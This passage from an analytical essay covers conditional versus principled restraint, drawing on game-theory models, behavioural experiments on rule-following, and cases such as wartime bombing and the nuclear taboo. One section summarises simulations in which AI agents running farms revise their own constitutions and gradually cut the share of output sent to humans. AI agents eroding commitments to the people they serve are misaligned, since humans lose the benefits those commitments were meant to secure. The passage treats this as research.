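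Stochastic stability depends on more than payoffs. Miękisz shows in *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players* that the selected outcome can change with the number of players and how they are matched. The calculation above also assumes that accidents are independent. If every mine on the hill received fuses from the same faulty batch, ten blasts in one year would be much less surprising.

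### Groups with different breaking points

The thirty companies all had the same threshold, but real actors' thresholds differ. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a hundred people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have. One has a threshold of 0, one of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, which brings in the second, and eventually all hundred are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 instead has a threshold of 2, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows.

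The two crowds are almost identical, so a newspaper that described the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens would be badly mistaken. In Granovetter's model, the share of people rioting at the next moment equals the share whose thresholds are no higher than the share rioting now. The process stops when the share rioting no longer changes from one moment to the next.

On the hill, a change in T shifts many thresholds at once. A company with a moral cost below 2 holds back if the share of others holding back is at least (2 − *m*)/(6 − T), as long as T is below 6. Suppose a hundred companies meet in random pairs at T = 5.1:

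- 10 have no moral cost and always blast;
- 30 have an *m* of 1.2 and hold back if at least 89 per cent of the others do;
- 40 have an *m* of 1.5 and hold back if at least 56 per cent do;
- 20 have an *m* of 2.5 and hold back regardless.

Ninety companies hold back. If T rises to 5.2, the thirty companies in the second group would have to be certain that everyone else would hold back, so they blast. That leaves sixty companies holding back. The third group now needs 62.5 per cent of companies to hold back, so its forty companies blast too, and only the twenty with firm convictions still hold back.

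Suppose instead that five companies in the second group had had an *m* of 2.5. When the other twenty-five stopped holding back, sixty-five companies would still have held back, enough for the third group to keep doing so. Firm conviction in five companies would thus have preserved the restraint of forty others, whose own convictions were no stronger than before.

Unconditional keepers support other companies' expectations in this way only if those companies want to hold back when enough others do. If half the companies on the hill never blast, a company with no moral cost will hold back at T = 3 if it expects a third of the rest to do so, but at T = 3.9 it needs to expect about 90 per cent of them to. Above T = 4, in a single round, the keepers make blasting more attractive, because a company that blasts gets more from a rival that holds back than from one that doesn't.

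The simulations by Odouard and colleagues, in which a minority of internalizers raised everyone else's cooperation, show the same dependence on payoffs. The internalizers made a significant difference only when the benefit of cooperation was about 3 to 3.5 times its cost. In most of that range they at least doubled cooperation, after allowing for acts done in error. Below that range, the group hardly cooperated even with internalizers present, and above it, the group cooperated without them.

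The internalizers changed the other agents' incentives. An agent caught defecting lost benefits that were larger when more agents cooperated, so each internalizer that cooperated gave selfish agents more to lose by being caught. In one of the two models, groups in which more than a fifth of the agents were internalizers sustained high cooperation 96 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for other groups.

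### Competition may replace the convinced

When cooperation was high, the internalizers' numbers fell because they cooperated more than selfish agents did. Cooperation then tended to fall as well, until internalizers could spread again. If a group depends on a minority with convictions, that minority may shrink because it succeeds in raising cooperation.

Competition between companies could have the same effect, because a moral cost influences what directors choose but earns their company nothing. Suppose half the companies on the hill never blast, the other half always do, and T is 5. In the first year, those that never blast earn 2 on average and the others earn 3.5. If each group's share of the industry next year is proportional to what it earned this year, the companies that never blast fall from 50 per cent of the industry to 36 after one year, 21 after two and 8 after three, even though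 no director has changed her mind.

At T = 3, however, once companies that hold back make up more than two thirds of the industry, competition favours them. The objection is strongest in the temptation form and when there are already few convinced actors.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) raised the objection that developers who select against selfishness in artificial agents may produce agents that compete less well, while other developers build more selfish ones. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, tested a version of this with a hundred simulated farms, each run by an AI agent under a short written constitution. The agents grew barley or hops, traded to make beer, and decided how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Agents that invested more were more likely to win new farms, which inherited their constitutions. The agents also revised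 their constitutions after every round.

When every farm began with a simple rule to send at least half its beer to humans, the rule soon weakened, and humans received 14 per cent of the beer over a hundred rounds. Their share was 22 per cent when the agents also refused to trade with partners who wouldn't commit to sharing. It was 27 per cent when the agents also refused partners who didn't apply the same test to others, but they then rejected so many trades that humans got hardly any more beer in total. Like the company that closes its road, these agents could penalise others without giving up their own principle.

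Chassang's mathematical model helps explain why the strictest rule eventually failed. Agents who follow it can drive out a few selfish newcomers by refusing to trade with them. But if they give away half their output, they lose this advantage once a third of the population is selfish, and repeated mutations eventually push the selfish share past that point. Chassang therefore tried a more pragmatic rule. Agents gave less to humans when their partner wouldn't commit to sharing, and relaxed their demands on partners when the average share sent to humans was low. Under this rule, humans received 33 per cent of the beer, and about a quarter more beer in total than under the strictest rule.

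Sharing still declined over time under the pragmatic rule. The simulation also let every agent read its partner's constitution, which real rivals can rarely do, and Chassang set high rates of turnover and mutation to save time and money. Even so, the results suggest that competition can favour a principle that requires the least restraint when few others follow it. Such a principle is closer to Ben's attitude to the sink than to Chloe's.

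Outsiders who benefit from restraint can also protect those who practise it. In the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), selection favours AI systems that give up some of their own payoff to serve humans only if humans direct their help towards those systems. Customers could do the same for the mines by paying more for ore from companies that don't blast. At T = 5, a premium worth 2 a round would be enough to keep such companies from falling behind, however few they were. If customers paid the same premium to every company, the companies that blast would keep their lead. At T = 8, the premium would have to be worth almost 4 when nearly every company held back, because a company that blasted would then find a restrained rival to exploit in almost every round.

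## Experiments on expectations, conviction and price

The moral costs and levels of confidence on the hill are invented numbers. Experimenters can measure something like them by paying people to break a rule and varying the payment or what people know about one another.

### Waiting at a red light

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tried to remove every ordinary reason for following a rule. They ran four sets of experiments with 14,034 participants, most of them American workers on Amazon's crowd-work site. A participant sits alone at a computer and moves a circle past a traffic light to a finishing line. She starts with a dollar and loses five cents a second. The instructions say that she will earn most by finishing as fast as she can, but that the rule is to wait until the light turns green, which takes 12 seconds. If she moves on before the light turns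 green, she harms nobody and isn't punished, and the experimenters don't know who she is.

Of 4,970 participants, 70 per cent waited at a traffic light, even though waiting cost them about 48 per cent of what they could have earned. Another 2,762 first had to answer questions about what they would earn by waiting and by not waiting, and 58 per cent of them waited. Making people think about the price therefore reduced compliance by 12 points. In a version without a traffic light, where the rule was to stay in a grey area until a cross disappeared, 60 per cent followed it.

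The rate was similar in other samples, at 60 per cent among students in a Nottingham laboratory, 53 per cent among 10- to 20-year-olds in Berlin and 55 per cent in a Swedish panel. In a different task, experimenters told people in five countries to put balls into a blue bucket, although a yellow one paid more, and 56 per cent obeyed. When people repeated that task a month later, those who had followed the rule the first time tended to follow it again.

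To find out how much of this depends on other people, Gächter and colleagues asked 159 new participants what they would do if up to a fifth of the others waited, if between one and two fifths did, and so on. Twenty per cent would wait in every case and 34 per cent in none. Another 31 per cent would wait once enough others did, and the remaining 15 per cent gave answers that fitted none of these patterns. Asking about others' disapproval instead of their conduct gave similar results. Gächter and colleagues estimate from all their data on the basic task that about 23 per cent of people follow the rule unconditionally and about 30 per cent conditionally.

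A little under a quarter of people behave like Chloe, but their reasons may be very different from hers, since jumping this light leaves no mess for anyone else to clean up. The task measures respect for rules as such. People may follow a rule more consistently when they understand its purpose, as Gächter and colleagues expect, or they may be more willing to break a pointless rule when following it costs more than a few cents.

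### Seeing others jump the light

In another experiment, participants saw up to six other circles on the screen, which replayed the movements of earlier participants. Of those who saw no other circles, 77 per cent waited at the red light, compared with 55 per cent of those who saw six others all ignore it. One rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered compliance by about eight percentage points, while a group that all followed the rule hardly raised it.

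The effect depended on the share of offenders, not their absolute number. One offender who was a participant's only companion had about as much effect as six offenders among six companions. If the same is true of rivals, a company with a single competitor is in a weak position, because a breach by that competitor means that all its rivals have committed one.

Participants who had watched offenders were still more likely to jump the light later, when they were alone again. In a separate test with 490 people, watching offenders made jumping the light seem less inappropriate but did not change how appropriate waiting seemed. Seeing how others behave can therefore gradually change what people believe others will tolerate.

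Compliance nevertheless fell much less than it does on the hill. When participants imagined that hardly anyone else waited, 28.5 per cent said they would wait, compared with 56 per cent when they imagined that nearly everyone did. If compliance rises in a straight line between these points, a ten-point fall in other people's compliance lowers a group's own by only about 3.4 points. By Granovetter's procedure for crowds, a group in which everyone keeps responding to everyone else would then settle at about 38 per cent compliance. This is a projection, since participants made only one choice with their peers in view. Restraint may fall less here because nobody at the traffic light loses money when somebody else jumps it, whereas a company that holds back while its rival blasts gets 0.

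### When conduct and approval point different ways

People who see others keeping a rule usually also believe that those others approve of it, so it is hard to tell which belief influences their behaviour. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, separated the two in a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. They pushed dividers' beliefs about what other dividers did, and about what those others thought one should do, towards fairness or selfishness. When the two beliefs conflicted, what dividers expected others to do predicted their own choices, and what they thought others considered right had no significant effect.

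A norm everybody still endorses may therefore offer little protection once people think others are breaking it. Bicchieri's definition of a social norm allows for this, but the other half of the finding fits her definition less well, because losing the normative expectation should matter too. The dividers look more like Elster's gardener, who watches only the gauge. However, a non-significant result in one game is weak evidence that approval makes no difference. Gächter and colleagues varied one belief at a time and found that the two beliefs had about equally strong effects. From the lowest to the highest level, disapproval raised compliance by 20 points and conformity raised it by 23.

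If approval matters because people want to be well thought of, it should stop mattering when nobody can find out what they did. Andrighetto, Grieco and Tummolini (2015), in *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms*, tested this with 318 students in Rome. In each pair, the first player could take a safe €5 for each of them or trust the second player. If she trusted him, he could keep €14 and leave her nothing, or he could roll a die. Rolling gave him €10 and her a five-in-six chance of €12. He could send her a message before she decided.

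In one version, the first player would learn what the second player had done, and 21 of 39 second players chose to roll. In another version, after the second player had written his message, the experimenters told him about a hidden way out. For €1, he could take the money and let the first player believe that the die had gone against her. Thirteen of 40 rolled, eight took the hidden way out and 19 kept the money openly. The share who kept it openly was almost the same in both versions, so those who paid to hide their choice would probably have rolled if they couldn't hide it.

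About a third of the players therefore rolled even though nobody could have detected a breach and a breach would have paid them €3 more. But the drop from 54 to 33 per cent may exaggerate the effect of secrecy. Players who had promised were more likely to roll, and even before anyone knew about the hidden way out, 70 per cent of the messages in the first version contained a promise, compared with 43 per cent in the second.

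Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that players who rolled unseen did so because they accepted that others were entitled to expect it of them. Their evidence is a correlation of about 0.3 between rolling and what a player thought others believed he ought to do. But rolling correlated almost as strongly with what the player himself thought he ought to do, so the players could have been following either a social norm they found legitimate or a moral norm they would have followed whatever others expected.

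### What a personal opinion is worth

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people's own opinion of a rule has made no difference to their conduct in many experiments. Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, found that it did matter. They asked 250 people to rate every possible move in four games twice, once by society's opinion and once by their own. About four weeks later, the same people came to a laboratory in Cologne and played the games for money. The two ratings differed in about half of all cases, so Bašić and Verrina could estimate separately how much each one mattered.

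The estimates can be converted into money. In the dictator game, where players divided €10, choosing a move she personally rated wholly appropriate over one she rated wholly inappropriate was worth about €3.70 to a player. The same difference in how she thought society rated the moves was worth about €2.10.

In half of the sessions, the players knew from the start that they would have to stand up afterwards, give their first names and read out their choices. This raised the value of society's opinion in the dictator game to about €5.40, while the value of the player's own opinion did not change significantly. Publicity also had an effect in a version of the game with a tax on giving, but not in two games about rejecting or punishing unfair offers. In situations where publicity matters, a new way of hiding a breach would weaken the influence of society's opinion without changing conviction.

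A figure such as €3.70 is the closest equivalent in these experiments to the directors' moral cost *m*. However, it is an average, and calculating it requires assuming that every euro counts equally, which is more plausible between €1 and €10 than between €1 and €1 million. Bašić and Verrina also did not change what players believed about others' behaviour, so a strong personal opinion might still depend on those beliefs.

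Publicity and conviction may also depend on each other. Bašić and Verrina cite an experiment by Cappelen and colleagues (2017) in which social pressure made people more generous only when there was already a moral argument for sharing.

### A norm that everyone would be better off without

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) changed the payoffs after people had settled into a norm, which none of the experiments above did. They divided 1,020 students in San Diego into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In every round a computer paired the members at random, and each chose blue or green. At first everybody earned more from blue, and blue became the norm. Then members' payoffs switched one by one, at random times, to favour green, and everyone knew this was happening. Partners who chose different colours both paid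 a penalty, and the one with the less popular colour paid more.

Suppose a share *q* of the group has moved to green, and let *p* be the largest possible penalty. Someone who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − *q*. If she then pays *p*(1 − *q*), her expected loss is *p*(1 − *q*)². Someone who stays with blue has an expected loss of *pq*². The first loss exceeds the second by *p*(1 − 2*q*), so a person who earns *b* more from green should move when *b* is greater than this, or when

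*q* > ½ − *b*/(2*p*).

This is the group's tipping threshold. Some people may move earlier because they expect to speed up change. In the model, a person who thinks her move will speed up change by *γ* rounds acts as if the benefit were (1 + *γ*)*b*. She is willing to go first if this is at least *p*.

| Tipping threshold | Benefit as a share of the largest penalty | Rounds a first mover must expect to save | Groups that abandoned blue |
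|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 0.14 | 6.1 | 0 of 6 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 1.5 | 6 of 6 |
| 23% | 0.54 | 0.9 | 5 of 6 |

Andreoni and colleagues estimated from the participants' choices that they expected to save 1.7 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If these beliefs follow a bell curve, more than half of the participants would have gone first at a threshold of 30 per cent, but only about one in a hundred at 43 per cent, so a group of 20 would usually have nobody willing to go first at the higher threshold. In their model, the dividing line was a threshold of about 35 per cent, where the benefit is 30 per cent of the largest penalty. The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of 24 groups.

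When groups could set the penalty themselves, they set it so high that only one in six abandoned blue. Members who had just lost money through a mismatch were especially likely to raise the penalty. They seem to have wanted to avoid the cost of the transition, although they would have been better off afterwards.

Andreoni and colleagues then kept the threshold at 43 per cent and tried to change what people expected. When members could state their preferred colour in a poll, five of six groups moved to green. Four of six moved when the instructions described how preferences had shifted in other groups. Three of six smaller groups moved, as did three of six groups that offered a reward to early movers. Only one of six moved when members got faster news about what others were choosing. This news discouraged people from trying because it quickly showed them that nearly everyone else was still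 choosing blue.

The poll ended the norm by revealing that the others would like to leave it too, although it changed no payoffs and committed nobody to anything. Restraint among rivals could end in the same way if they hold back mainly because they expect each other to. If they would all now prefer to abandon that restraint together, one frank meeting might be enough to end it, even though years of growing disadvantages had not. Outside the laboratory, an event that everybody notices can have the same effect as the poll. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* gives the example of shaking hands, an age-old norm that suddenly became inappropriate when COVID-19 broke out.

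But as with the railway's offer, anyone who switched alone lost money, so the long survival of blue gives little evidence about restraint at T = 5.

### Minorities, and norms formed in danger

The participants in San Diego earned more from green once their payoffs had switched. A minority that has nothing to gain from change can also overturn a convention. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues let ten online groups agree on a name for a pictured face, then added people whose only task was to keep using a different name. These people tended to win over the whole group if they made up at least about a quarter of it. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* contrasts this with classical stability analysis, under which 51 per cent would have to change first.

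The threshold of a quarter does not apply generally. Andreoni and colleagues report that their model also correctly predicts which of Centola's groups changed, but in their own experiment the threshold ranged from 23 to 43 per cent, depending on the payoffs. The rule in Centola's experiment, a name for a face, was also about as arbitrary as a rule can be, and nobody had a stake in keeping it.

It also matters who is in the minority. In Andreoni's groups, those who moved first tended to be more willing to take risks and less inclined to conform. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue, even in groups that did change. *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* examines people who always oppose the majority. They help a population leave a choice that has become worse and return to it if it improves. This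 takes only about half as many of them as it would people who ignore social pressure. By the same reasoning, a few habitual dissenters could help restore restraint after it had collapsed, but they would be the first to abandon it while it held.

Some norms are stronger because people formed them under threat. In *Evidence from a Long-Term Experiment that Collective Risks Change Social Norms and Promote Cooperation*, Áron Székely and colleagues (2021) had people play a collective-risk game for 30 days. In such games, members of a group that contributes too little may lose the money they kept. A higher risk of loss led to stronger norms of contributing, which eroded less when the risk later changed. On the hill, companies that had begun to hold back after a fatal landslide might therefore keep holding back for some time after engineers had made the slope safer. The experiment doesn't show whether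 this effect would last through a company's lease, which may run for ten years, as the managers who remember the landslide retire.

### The price of honesty

Conviction ought to depend less on other people, but it may depend on the price of acting on it. In *Preferences for Truthfulness*, Rajna Gibson, Carmen Tanner and Alexander Wagner (2013) asked participants to imagine running a company and announcing its earnings. Participants could make more money by announcing a false figure, and the experimenters varied how much more. Many told the truth at some amounts and lied at others. Gibson and colleagues could therefore reject the idea that everyone either lies whenever it pays or never lies.

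This is the expected result if everyone has a price, meaning an amount of money for which they would lie. A population's honesty should then usually decline gradually as lying becomes more profitable, because people's prices differ and each person's lie does little to make the next person lie. The decline would be sudden only if many people had nearly the same price or if they watched one another.

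How much money people give up to follow a rule also depends on the rule. Gächter and colleagues note that people in experiments on honesty forgo about 75 per cent of what they could gain by cheating, while people in dictator games give away only about 28 per cent of what they could keep. Someone who estimated the strength of moral norms from generosity alone would underestimate how many people refuse to lie. The 75 per cent is an average, so it could combine a few people who cheat as much as possible with many who never cheat.

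Offering people more money to compromise on some values can strengthen their resistance. Jeremy Ginges and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Conflict*, presented hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers and to Palestinian refugees and students. Each deal required a concession on something many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Adding a material benefit made people who held it sacred more opposed to the deal and more supportive of violence against it. Their opposition weakened if the other side made a painful symbolic concession that brought them no material gain.

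A single fixed number *m* can't represent this reaction, because a better offer could then only make acceptance more likely. One could say that *m* rises when somebody offers money, because the offer is an insult, but then the source of the gain matters as well as its size. Companies on the hill get T from a rise in the price of ore, which isn't an insult and may be easier to accept than money from an enemy who wants to buy their principles. The participants were also judging deals on paper, and people lose nothing by rejecting hypothetical money.

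### When a penalty weakens an obligation

When people hold back partly out of conviction, adding a penalty may weaken their restraint. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes came late to fetch their children, so that a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals increased and eventually about doubled. They stayed at the higher level after the centres abolished the fine some three months later. The four centres that never introduced a fine saw no similar change.

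One explanation is that parents had felt bad about imposing on the teacher, but the fine made her extra time seem like a service they were buying. Economists call it crowding out when an external incentive displaces a moral or social motive. Suppose a parent gains *g* by being late and has a moral reluctance of *m*. Without a fine, she is late if *g* is greater than *m*. If a fine of *F* reduces her reluctance to *m*′, she is late if *g* is greater than *m*′ + *F*. The fine therefore makes her more likely to be late if the reduction in her reluctance, *m* − *m*′, is greater than *F*.

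The same could happen on the hill. Suppose T = 6, a director has an *m* of 2.5, and her rival holds back. Blasting would gain her 2, which is less than her moral cost, so she also holds back. If the government introduces a fine of 1 and she comes to see it as the price of a blasting permit, her moral cost might fall to 0.5. She then blasts, because the fine and her remaining moral cost add up to only 1.5.

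Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that doesn't involve conscience. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and might have feared that the centre would refuse to keep their child. The fine showed them that the consequences were mild, and they still knew this after it was abolished. On this explanation, a clear penalty can weaken restraint when it replaces a vague threat that people had overestimated.

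Penalties do not always reduce compliance. Gächter and colleagues tested several versions of the traffic-light task, each with a different group of about 500 people. In the basic version, 55 per cent waited. When jumping the light cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, 61 per cent waited. Adding a 10 per cent chance that offenders would lose all their earnings barely changed the rate, to 62 per cent, but a 90 per cent chance raised it to 78 per cent.

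The weak penalty was too small to make waiting profitable. A person who waits keeps about 52 per cent of what she could have earned. One who jumps the light keeps, on average, 90 per cent if the risk of punishment is 10 per cent, and 10 per cent if the risk is 90 per cent. Someone who cared only about average earnings would be indifferent if the risk were about 48 per cent. The weak penalty also didn't reduce the share of people who would wait whatever others did or thought, which was 39 per cent without it and 41 per cent with it.

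The result may differ from Haifa's because of what people were used to. The parents had lived with an unwritten obligation before there was a charge for breaking it, while the participants at the traffic light learned of the rule and the penalty at the same time. A small chance of losing everything also looks less like a price than a fixed charge does. The day-care centres are probably the closer comparison for rivals who have held back for years without any formal penalty.

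The share who would wait regardless of what others did rose from 27 per cent in the basic version to 57 per cent with the strong penalty. The penalty is unlikely to have given them a conviction, since it made waiting the better option.

### From a dollar to a boardroom

The experiments support the distinction between the two kinds of breaking point, but they don't show where either lies for a company or a state. Expectations can break down even when material payoffs stay the same, as the poll in San Diego and the offenders at the traffic light show. If people lose money by acting differently from others, a whole group may change its behavior together. People seem to abandon their convictions at different prices. A moral norm may therefore still restrain some people at a price where a convention has already failed, although a badly designed incentive can weaken the norm without raising the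 price.

Small stakes make it difficult to tell how much people would give up to follow a rule. A person who waits at the light gives up less than 50 cents. She may value following the rule at a fixed amount of about that size, which a larger payment would easily outweigh, or she may be willing to give up half of any sum. An experiment with only one stake cannot distinguish these two explanations, but they lead to very different predictions about a company that could gain fifty million dollars by breaking a rule. Survey experiments on the use of nuclear weapons describe much larger stakes, but respondents do not face the consequences of their answers.

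Organisations also combine individual convictions in ways that these experiments leave out. Suppose a company chose five directors at random from a population in which 23 per cent keep a rule unconditionally. These people would form a majority on only about 8 per cent of boards, but at least one of them would sit on about 73 per cent and could prevent a breach if the decision had to be unanimous. The same distribution of convictions could produce a company that nearly always breaks the rule when its rival does or one that usually keeps it, depending on whether a breach requires a majority or a unanimous vote. Real boards are not random samples, since companies may promote people partly for their willingness to pursue a gain.

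A company also employs people to work out what each option is worth. In the traffic-light task, two questions about earnings reduced compliance by 12 points, and a finance department routinely asks such questions. But a company usually has more to fear from discovery than an anonymous participant does, and its staff may refuse to carry out an order. Which difference matters most probably varies by case. A student in San Diego also knew exactly what she would earn from green, whereas a government deciding whether to use a new weapon has to guess what it would gain, and its officials may still disagree about the answer years later.

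## Historical cases of restraint when payoffs changed

In September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the countries entering the war not to bomb civilians from the air. Britain, France and Germany agreed, provided their opponents did the same. German aircraft bombed Warsaw that month, but Britain and Germany largely spared each other's cities until the following summer. In May 1940, after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, the British cabinet approved raids on industry in the Ruhr. In August, German crews who had apparently lost their way dropped bombs on London. Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the next night, and in September Germany began to bomb London on purpose. By 1942 the Royal Air Force was aiming at the centres of German cities.

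Both governments had made their restraint conditional from the start, and an apparent accident helped to end it, just as an accidental blast can end restraint between companies that play Trigger. The limit was also hard to recognise, because a raid on a factory kills people who live beside it, and those on the ground can't tell what the crew was aiming at. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* cites the collapse of the norm against bombing civilians as an example of what happens when there is no clear line at which to stop.

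A ban on gas draws a clearer line, since a shell either contains gas or doesn't. Britain, Germany and the United States all had large stocks in the Second World War, but none of them used gas on the battlefield against the others. Italy had used it in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, both against enemies with little ability to retaliate with gas. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to calculate whether using gas would benefit Britain and to leave morality out of it. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate. Churchill's restraint, at least, seems to have depended on the enemy's ability to retaliate.

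Jeffrey Legro, in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), attributes the difference between bombing and gas to the cultures of the armed forces. The Royal Air Force was organized around long-range bombing, while no major service had a similar commitment to gas. Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the long-standing stigma against poison and a series of treaties had led people to see gas as a separate category of weapon, whatever its military value. Schelling (2005), in *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, notes that General Eisenhower, as far as we know, never proposed using gas in Europe as one would use a bullet, though as president he spoke of nuclear weapons in those terms.

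In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, James Morrow (2007) looked for reciprocity in twentieth-century wars. He rated how well each warring state complied with rules on subjects such as prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons, and compared its record with its opponent's. States tended to comply when their opponents did, especially if both had ratified the relevant treaty. Ratification was also associated with better conduct among democracies, but not among other states. Most restraint in war therefore looks conditional, though the correlation may exaggerate this, because two armies can also behave alike when they face the same desperate conditions.

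### Britain and the slave trade

Reciprocity can't explain Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, because its rivals went on trading. Parliament banned the trade for British subjects in 1807, and the navy spent much of the next sixty years trying to stop other countries' traders. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that the campaign killed about 5,000 British people and cost nearly 2 per cent of national income a year.

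Much of the estimated cost is business lost to foreign sugar planters, so the estimate depends on a guess about how the British Caribbean would have fared otherwise. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the islands' economy was already in decline, which would mean Britain gave up less than estimated. Seymour Drescher later replied that the economy was still thriving when Parliament acted. Even if the true cost was a fraction of the estimate, Britain bore a loss that its rivals did not.

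Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade may have required only a few people to have strong convictions. Kaufmann and Pape give much of the credit to religious campaigners whose support governments needed when Parliament was closely divided.

### Schelling's convention

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although several nuclear powers have since fought and lost wars. Schelling's explanation is that "it is simply an established convention that nuclear weapons are different."

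Size alone doesn't separate nuclear weapons from conventional ones. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Schelling asks what would be so terrible about using one against a submarine far out at sea, or to block a mountain pass. One answer is that everybody can recognise the line between nuclear explosives and all others, but there is no natural place to stop between the smallest nuclear weapon and the largest. He compares this to a recovering alcoholic's reason for refusing one little drink.

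People have defended the convention against using nuclear explosives even where breaking it need not have hurt anyone. A proposal in the 1970s was to generate electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts dismiss it unanimously, without feeling any need to argue. Others opposed digging canals and harbours with nuclear explosives because this would get the world used to such explosives.

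In every case of non-use that Schelling discusses outside the Soviet-American confrontation, the opponent had no nuclear weapons. North Vietnam, for example, had no nuclear restraint to offer in return for America's. If a convention against using nuclear weapons restrained the United States in Vietnam, the other parties to it must have been the other nuclear powers, which might have found it easier to use their own weapons in later wars if the United States had used its weapons first. President Johnson said in 1964 that no nation had used the atom against another for "19 peril-filled years". Schelling takes him to have implied that the nuclear states had built up an investment in non-use, and a government that used even one weapon would have put that investment at risk.

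The superpowers' military spending is the best evidence that each expected restraint from the other. In the 1960s the United States pressed its allies to build up conventional forces in Europe. The Soviet Union officially denied that a war there could stay non-nuclear, but it too spent heavily on forces, such as aircraft for dropping conventional bombs, that would have been useless if such a war were bound to become nuclear. Schelling calls this arms control, as real as if the two sides had signed a treaty.

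He doesn't claim to know whether the tradition could have survived a breach. If Nixon had used nuclear weapons in Vietnam, the horror of Hiroshima might have returned with greater force. Or other governments might have concluded that the weapons were useful, and the Soviet Union might then have used them in Afghanistan.

### Tannenwald's taboo

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald thinks that moral belief played a larger part in nuclear restraint. Her paper *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) defines the nuclear taboo as the belief that it is wrong to use nuclear weapons first, and distinguishes this belief from not using them. A state might leave its weapons unused for years because it had no good target. Conversely, American leaders were already speaking of a taboo in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any tradition of non-use.

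In 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told colleagues that they must somehow "remove the taboo from the use of" nuclear weapons, because he thought the distinction between them and other weapons was false. Whatever restrained Dulles was therefore not his own conviction. The administration also declared in a policy document that nuclear weapons would be as available for use as other munitions, but Schelling remarks that declaring a taboo extinct does not easily dispel it, even in the mind of the person who declares it.

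Tannenwald argues that somebody had to make the line between nuclear and conventional weapons a focal point, because focal points depend on culture and politics. This answers a possible defence of Schelling's explanation, that the line prevailed because it was the obvious focal point. Soldiers had traditionally held that the morality of a weapon depends on how one uses it. The rival view, that any use of a nuclear weapon is wrong, gained ground through a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons. For decades, the American government resisted efforts to ban the use of nuclear weapons. The stalemate between the superpowers contributed to the taboo only in the 1960s, after it had tentatively emerged.

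The chronology makes it hard to argue that the nuclear powers designed the line against nuclear use for their own benefit. Schelling's memory of the Korean War supports Tannenwald here, since he doesn't recall Americans worrying much at the time about showing that nuclear weapons were usable. But people may go on respecting a line for reasons other than those that created it. Once protesters had drawn this one, even a leader with no moral objection to nuclear weapons had reason to fear how others would respond if he crossed it.

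Tannenwald's strongest cases are wars in which the enemy could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. In her book *The Nuclear Taboo*, she asks why the United States did not use a small nuclear weapon on Iraqi troops in the desert in 1991, when it would have been militarily useful and killed few civilians. She argues that any adequate explanation of non-use must include the taboo, but she does not claim that the taboo explains most of it. Fear of retaliation and concern for reputation also played a part. Schelling's convention could also explain this restraint, because using even a small weapon would have set a precedent.

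The two explanations differ more clearly on what should happen when nuclear weapons become more useful. A leader who follows a convention only to avoid later losses will use the weapons once the immediate gain outweighs those expected losses, whereas the gain should hardly matter to a leader who has internalized a taboo.

### Making the bomb more useful

Researchers cannot rerun the Gulf War with a larger military advantage, so they have asked members of the public about hypothetical wars. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains the reasoning behind the first of these experiments. If people regard nuclear use as taboo, changing its costs and benefits should not easily change their belief that it is wrong.

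In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda had a nuclear laboratory in Syria. They randomly assigned respondents different estimates of how likely a nuclear or a conventional strike was to destroy it. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike was only half as likely to succeed, about half did. Roughly three in ten people therefore seem willing to switch to the nuclear strike when the conventional one becomes that much less likely to work.

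People who opposed nuclear use did so mainly because they feared a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This reasoning is much closer to Schelling's convention than to Tannenwald's taboo. However, half of the respondents still preferred the conventional strike when it was far less likely to work, and the experiment can't distinguish those who would never use nuclear weapons from those who would use them for a larger advantage.

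### Raising the number of victims

Immediately after the war, 85 per cent of Americans supported the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By 2015 the figure had fallen to 45 per cent, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. The decline could mean that Americans had come to accept a taboo on using nuclear weapons, or only that they no longer felt the pressures of 1945.

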